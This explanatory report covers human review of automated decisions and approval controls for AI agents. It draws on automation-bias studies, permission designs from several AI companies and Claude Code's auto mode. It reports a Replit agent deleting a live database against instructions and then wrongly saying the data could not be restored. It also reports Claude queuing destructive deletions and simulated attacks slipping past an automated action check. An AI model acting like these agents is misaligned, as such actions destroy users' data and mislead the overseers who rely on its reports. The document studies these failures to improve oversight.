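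Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

### When a second look reduces errors

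All these rules assume that a person can improve on the machine's answer, but a reviewer can also spoil answers that were right. Suppose a machine gets 5% of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but overturns 3% of the correct answers. The error rate after the review is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0535

or about 5.4%, slightly worse than the machine alone. More generally, let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors only if

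*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its answers. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an insurer sends clinicians only the requests that its software would deny, the clinicians can turn a denial into an approval but not the reverse. Most of their mistakes will cost the insurer money without harming a patient, so even a fairly unreliable reviewer may do more good than harm.

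### Experiments on automation bias

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram was shown with a rating supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of these ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
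|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those 12 mammograms right.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more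 than this difference.

Hiring is closer to the decisions that Article 22 covers. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. People who worked alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time. This weakens the case for relying on human reviewers to keep a discriminatory system in check, because people who chose fairly without the AI's influence followed its bias.

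The design of the task also affects how well people review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in a data-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Many workplaces impose a similar burden, for instance by letting employees agree with the software in one click but requiring a written justification if they disagree. In the study, people who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than those who were enthusiastic about it.

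These experiments can underestimate or overestimate how well real reviewers catch errors. Nobody's loan or health was at stake, so participants had less reason to be careful than a real reviewer. But the planted errors were far more common than errors usually are in a working system, and people are worse at noticing rare errors. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row may well do worse than Qazi's doctors.

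### Whether people and machines do better together

A reviewer with automation bias can still be useful overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

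The average combines gains and losses. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than either alone where people were better than the AI, but adding a person where the AI was better made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. People who are good at a task can probably also judge when to ignore the machine.

The pooled experiments mostly predate chatbots that can discuss a case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained only a small part of its advantage.

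In a later, more encouraging trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients whose cases had no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain part of the gain. The doctors no longer made GPT-4's answers worse, but they did not clearly improve on them. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a reviewer who cannot examine the patient now has even less room to improve on their answers.

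### What AI decided in the Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of this kind of teamwork between people and AI comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that procedure or AI-supported screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*).

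The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier mammograms the AI marked suspicious areas. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, but for the 1% with the highest risk, the trial's instructions were to call her back unless the alarm was obviously false.

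| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. But only 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings, a 12% drop in the rate that was not statistically significant. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial gives good evidence that AI support is at least as safe as a second radiologist, but it is too early to say how many lives AI support saves.

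For most women, the AI replaced a second human check. It had the final say over how many people looked at each mammogram, but radiologists still decided what happened to the woman. Because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, the study does not show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary.

German screening units tried a different arrangement, in which the machine monitors the person, as Fitts and his colleagues had recommended in 1951. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) describes software that prompts radiologists to look again at a mammogram they have judged normal if the AI rates it highly suspicious. The radiologist still makes the final decision. These prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among about 260,000 women.

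### Reviewers at work

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and since 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override the score.

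In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same office. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the software had decided alone.

These call screeners reduced a disparity, whereas the participants in Wilson's hiring experiment copied one, most likely because the screeners had information of their own. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, while Wilson's participants had little besides the applications and the AI's recommendation. The screeners had also done the job before they had the software.

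Employees with less information and less freedom seldom disagree with a machine. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) attributes this partly to a lack of time and fear of a supervisor's reaction. The Dutch tax authority's software flagged childcare benefit applications that it scored as likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the employees who reviewed them were not told why the scores were high.

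### Repairing review

This evidence may mean that review fails mainly because organisations set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. The Polish staff formally had the power, but their working conditions discouraged them from using it.

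Giving doctors more time for each claim is the most obvious way to improve review, and the most expensive. Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for two months. An insurer that had to pay for that might approve more of the small claims automatically, which would be sensible.

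Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine, as in Allegheny County. An employer can ask them to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people were less likely to accept wrong AI advice when a system used design features like this one than when it only showed them explanations. People liked these designs less, so an office that let staff choose whether to use them would probably lose the benefit.

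Whether employees can really overrule a machine depends on what happens to them when they do. If they need a supervisor's signature to reject the machine's answer but not to accept it, they have an incentive to agree. Asking them for reasons in both cases, at least for a random sample of decisions, would remove that incentive.

Audits can show whether human review works. Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens. A benefits office could likewise add invented cases with known errors to its reviewers' work. If reviewers caught the errors in 30 of 50 such cases, their true detection rate would probably be between about 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to distinguish useful review from automatic approval. The audit should also include correctly decided cases, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

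Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Patients were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if the decline is real, reviewers need regular practice without AI.

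### Moving the duty to the institution

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reaches a harsher conclusion. Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do. He argues that such policies are worse than useless because the presence of a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and the software company blame that person when it goes wrong, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

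Green would put the duty on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision and show by experiment that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Crootof and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that people in the loop serve purposes other than correcting errors. Someone who loses their benefits may reasonably want another person to hear them out, even if the machine is usually right. This is a good reason to provide a hearing, but it doesn't show that the hearing makes the algorithm safe, nor does it justify review by an employee who clicks "confirm" without ever speaking to the person affected.

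Another difficulty is that institutions also fail. From 2015 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people, often for money they did not owe. It also removed much of the checking that staff had done. Government lawyers had warned that the method needed a change in the law, but ministers and officials went ahead without one. Green can answer that public approval is meant to prevent this, but a government determined to save money might get a bad system approved. Only the people handling individual cases would then be in a position to notice.

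Green's argument is strongest where reviewers see only the machine's output, which was nearly true of the Dutch employees. It is weaker for Allegheny County, where workers corrected the software using information it lacked. Still, his demand for evidence makes sense in both places. Nobody would know that the Allegheny workers were useful if researchers had not studied their decisions, and an agency can run such a study much more easily than a family can prove that a reviewer was not paying attention.

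European law already moves a little in this direction. The SCHUFA ruling places duties on the company that produces the credit score, not only on the bank employee who acts on it. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, to assess the risks to people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight but need not include evidence that the oversight works.

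## AI agents and the approval of their actions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by sending email, buying things or changing files. Someone using an agent may have to check dozens of actions for a single request, while a caseworker reviewing benefit claims usually has one machine recommendation to check per claim. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which keep working in the background. They can make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. At first only people on the expensive Pro plan could use them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan on 2 December.

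The user of an agent can give it standing permission for some actions, make it ask before others, and stop it partway through a task. An agent's speed is a reason to make it ask first, because it may finish deleting a folder before the user can object. Unlike a car, which would crash if it waited for permission to brake, the agent can usually wait an hour to delete the folder without harming anyone.

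OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which describes an earlier product, explains that a user can pause the agent, ask for a summary of its progress, or end the task and keep the partial results. These overrides help only if the user knows what the agent is doing, but people use dots so that they can do something else.

Deactivating an agent can take several steps. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, tells users to pause the agent's routines, sign out of websites on the agent's computer, and revoke its access in each connected service. Deleting the agent does not remove its files or end its browser sessions.

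### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four standing permissions for connected apps such as email. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take every supported action without asking. OpenAI considers an action riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. The standard account-wide menu omits the most permissive setting, but a user may be able to choose it for a single app.

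Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser agent. The user approves each action in one, an automated check reviews actions in another, and the third has no review. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to grant another program access or enter potentially sensitive information, and some actions are always forbidden. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, has a simpler rule based on whether a tool only reads data or also changes it.

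| Action | OpenAI, connected apps | Anthropic, browser agent | Mistral, connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | User can allow it in advance | Depends on the mode | Usually safe to allow in advance |
| Send a message | Higher risk; may need approval | Depends on the mode | Manual approval recommended at first |
| Delete something | Higher risk; may need approval | Permanent deletion forbidden | Manual approval recommended at first |
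| Buy something | Higher risk; may need approval | Forbidden | No specific rule |

OpenAI applies a stricter rule when dots buy something. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the real card number.

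Anthropic's ban on purchases works like the interlock that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. It protects even users who approve everything without looking, but they have to make every legitimate purchase themselves. OpenAI's rule makes the agent more useful but depends more on the user paying attention.

At work, the person who sets an agent's permissions may not be the one who runs it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business* explains that, by default, these agents ask before changing data, but that some apps can be set to "never ask". An employee could then start an agent that sends messages under a permission a colleague gave months earlier.

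### Booking a trip

Suppose a user in Chicago asks an agent to book a flight to Denver and two nights in a hotel, leaving in three weeks and spending at most $900. The agent finds a flight for $380 and a hotel for $410.

| Step | Can the user undo it? | Does it spend money or bind the user? | Prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and compare prices | Nothing to undo | No | No, if the user has allowed reading |
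| Give the airline the traveller's details | No | No | Yes, together with the purchase |
| Buy the flight | Yes, for a short time; then it depends on the ticket | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve a hotel with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | Yes, after the deadline | Yes, together with the flight |
| Add the trip to the calendar | Yes | No | No |
| Email the arrival time to a client | No | Possibly, if the client makes plans around it | Yes, unless the user has approved the message |

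US rules make a flight booking easier to undo. For tickets booked at least a week before departure, an airline selling directly to passengers must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation within 24 hours. An agent could use a free hold to keep the price while it waits for the user's approval.

The agent should make its main request for approval after it has found both the flight and the hotel, but before it pays for either. If it asked about the flight first, the user might buy the ticket and then discover that every hotel in Denver was full. The request should show the traveller's name, the dates, the airports, the total price and the last day to cancel. The user would still have to approve the two payments separately with ChatGPT Wallet, and would make both payments themselves with Anthropic's browser agent. Some airlines will not deal with agents at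 all, and Constantin reports that United announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over completely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A $900 limit would stop an agent from booking a luxury hotel, but not from buying a $380 ticket for the wrong week. Few people would set a grocery limit low enough to stop an agent from buying a dozen eggs for $31, as OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, did in February 2025, according to AARP.

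### Whether people read the prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approved 97% of its requests to take an action.

That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because the study changed only the text on the screen.

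| | Dangerous commands caught, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode, an automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Caught by auto mode but approved by the tester | 800 |
| Caught by the tester but allowed by auto mode | 6 |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If both the tester and auto mode had reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

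The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than programmers would be with their own work. But a programmer would have to be several times as careful as these testers to match auto mode. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent runs for hours without interruption. More importantly, it did not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the same test.

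A second comparison used real work from May and June 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower for that reason alone.

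Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the protection, just as drivers turn off systems that brake needlessly. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. By June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

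A simple calculation suggests that prompts are more worthwhile when the agent reserves them for risky commands. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $1 per command. If the user catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, a prompt prevents about 14 cents of damage, but it takes perhaps ten seconds of a programmer's time, which costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour. Now suppose the agent asks only about commands with a one in 100 chance of doing that damage. Each prompt then prevents about $13.60 of damage for the same 17 cents, even if the user is no more attentive.

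Users do seem to think harder about larger questions. They rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some may just have wanted a different plan, so this does not prove that they noticed more dangers. But it suggests that people read plans, which is a good reason to show the Denver traveller one complete itinerary.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode checks the agent's actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI offers a similar automatic review, and its *Permission modes* warns that the review can make mistakes.

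An automated check can be fooled too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with simulated attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were much more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the figures do not give the miss rate in normal use. The check may also miss the same problems that the agent misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

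### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it when he tried.

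Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. The agent could still delete the database, and nothing checked whether Lemkin had approved the command. He could not override the deletion because he learnt of it only afterwards.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones that customers use. It also said it would make restoring a project easier and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases was the most important change, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching. Making data easier to restore reduces the harm from mistakes that still happen.

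Anthropic describes a similar accident that its automated check prevented. During a long session inside the company, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running software). It had also lined up deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person reading prompts could also have caught them, but people are hardly reliable at this after several hours of routine requests.

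### Acting at once to contain an attack

The Denver booking, like most tasks people give agents, doesn't justify emergency authority. A cheap fare may disappear while the user is asleep, but the user loses only money and could have approved a maximum price the evening before.

Computer security has better cases, such as ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. It can spread faster than staff can respond. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that in 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that looked like ransomware, brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

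Microsoft's Defender security software can contain an attack without human approval. It can make the protected computers on a network refuse connections from an infected one, or block an account that an attacker has taken over. Microsoft described a June 2023 attack on an industrial engineering company by criminals using the Akira ransomware. Defender blocked the stolen account, and the attackers failed to encrypt the computers that Defender protected.

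Suppose ransomware infects five more computers every minute. It will infect 100 if an analyst takes 20 minutes to respond, but five if software isolates the first computer after one minute. If each infection takes up eight hours of work, early isolation saves 760 hours. If needlessly isolating a laptop takes up 20 minutes of its owner's time, isolation saves time on average when the probability of a real infection is above about 0.04%.

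At that threshold the software could isolate more than 2,000 healthy laptops for every real attack, and the company would probably turn the function off. Microsoft instead has Defender act only when several kinds of evidence, such as activity on computers, in email and in user accounts, together indicate an attack with high confidence. Administrators can exclude devices and accounts from automatic containment. For some essential servers, Defender blocks only certain kinds of connection so that the rest of the network can keep working. Staff can see each action and reverse it from a central console.

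A false activation is difficult to reverse if it disables the equipment needed to undo it. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus. Many computers kept restarting or lost their network connection, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

An AI agent guarding a network could reasonably have the same narrow authority as Defender. It should not also be allowed to wipe the infected computer, because that would destroy the owner's files and the evidence of how the attacker got in. Once the computer is isolated, the decision whether to wipe it can wait for a person.
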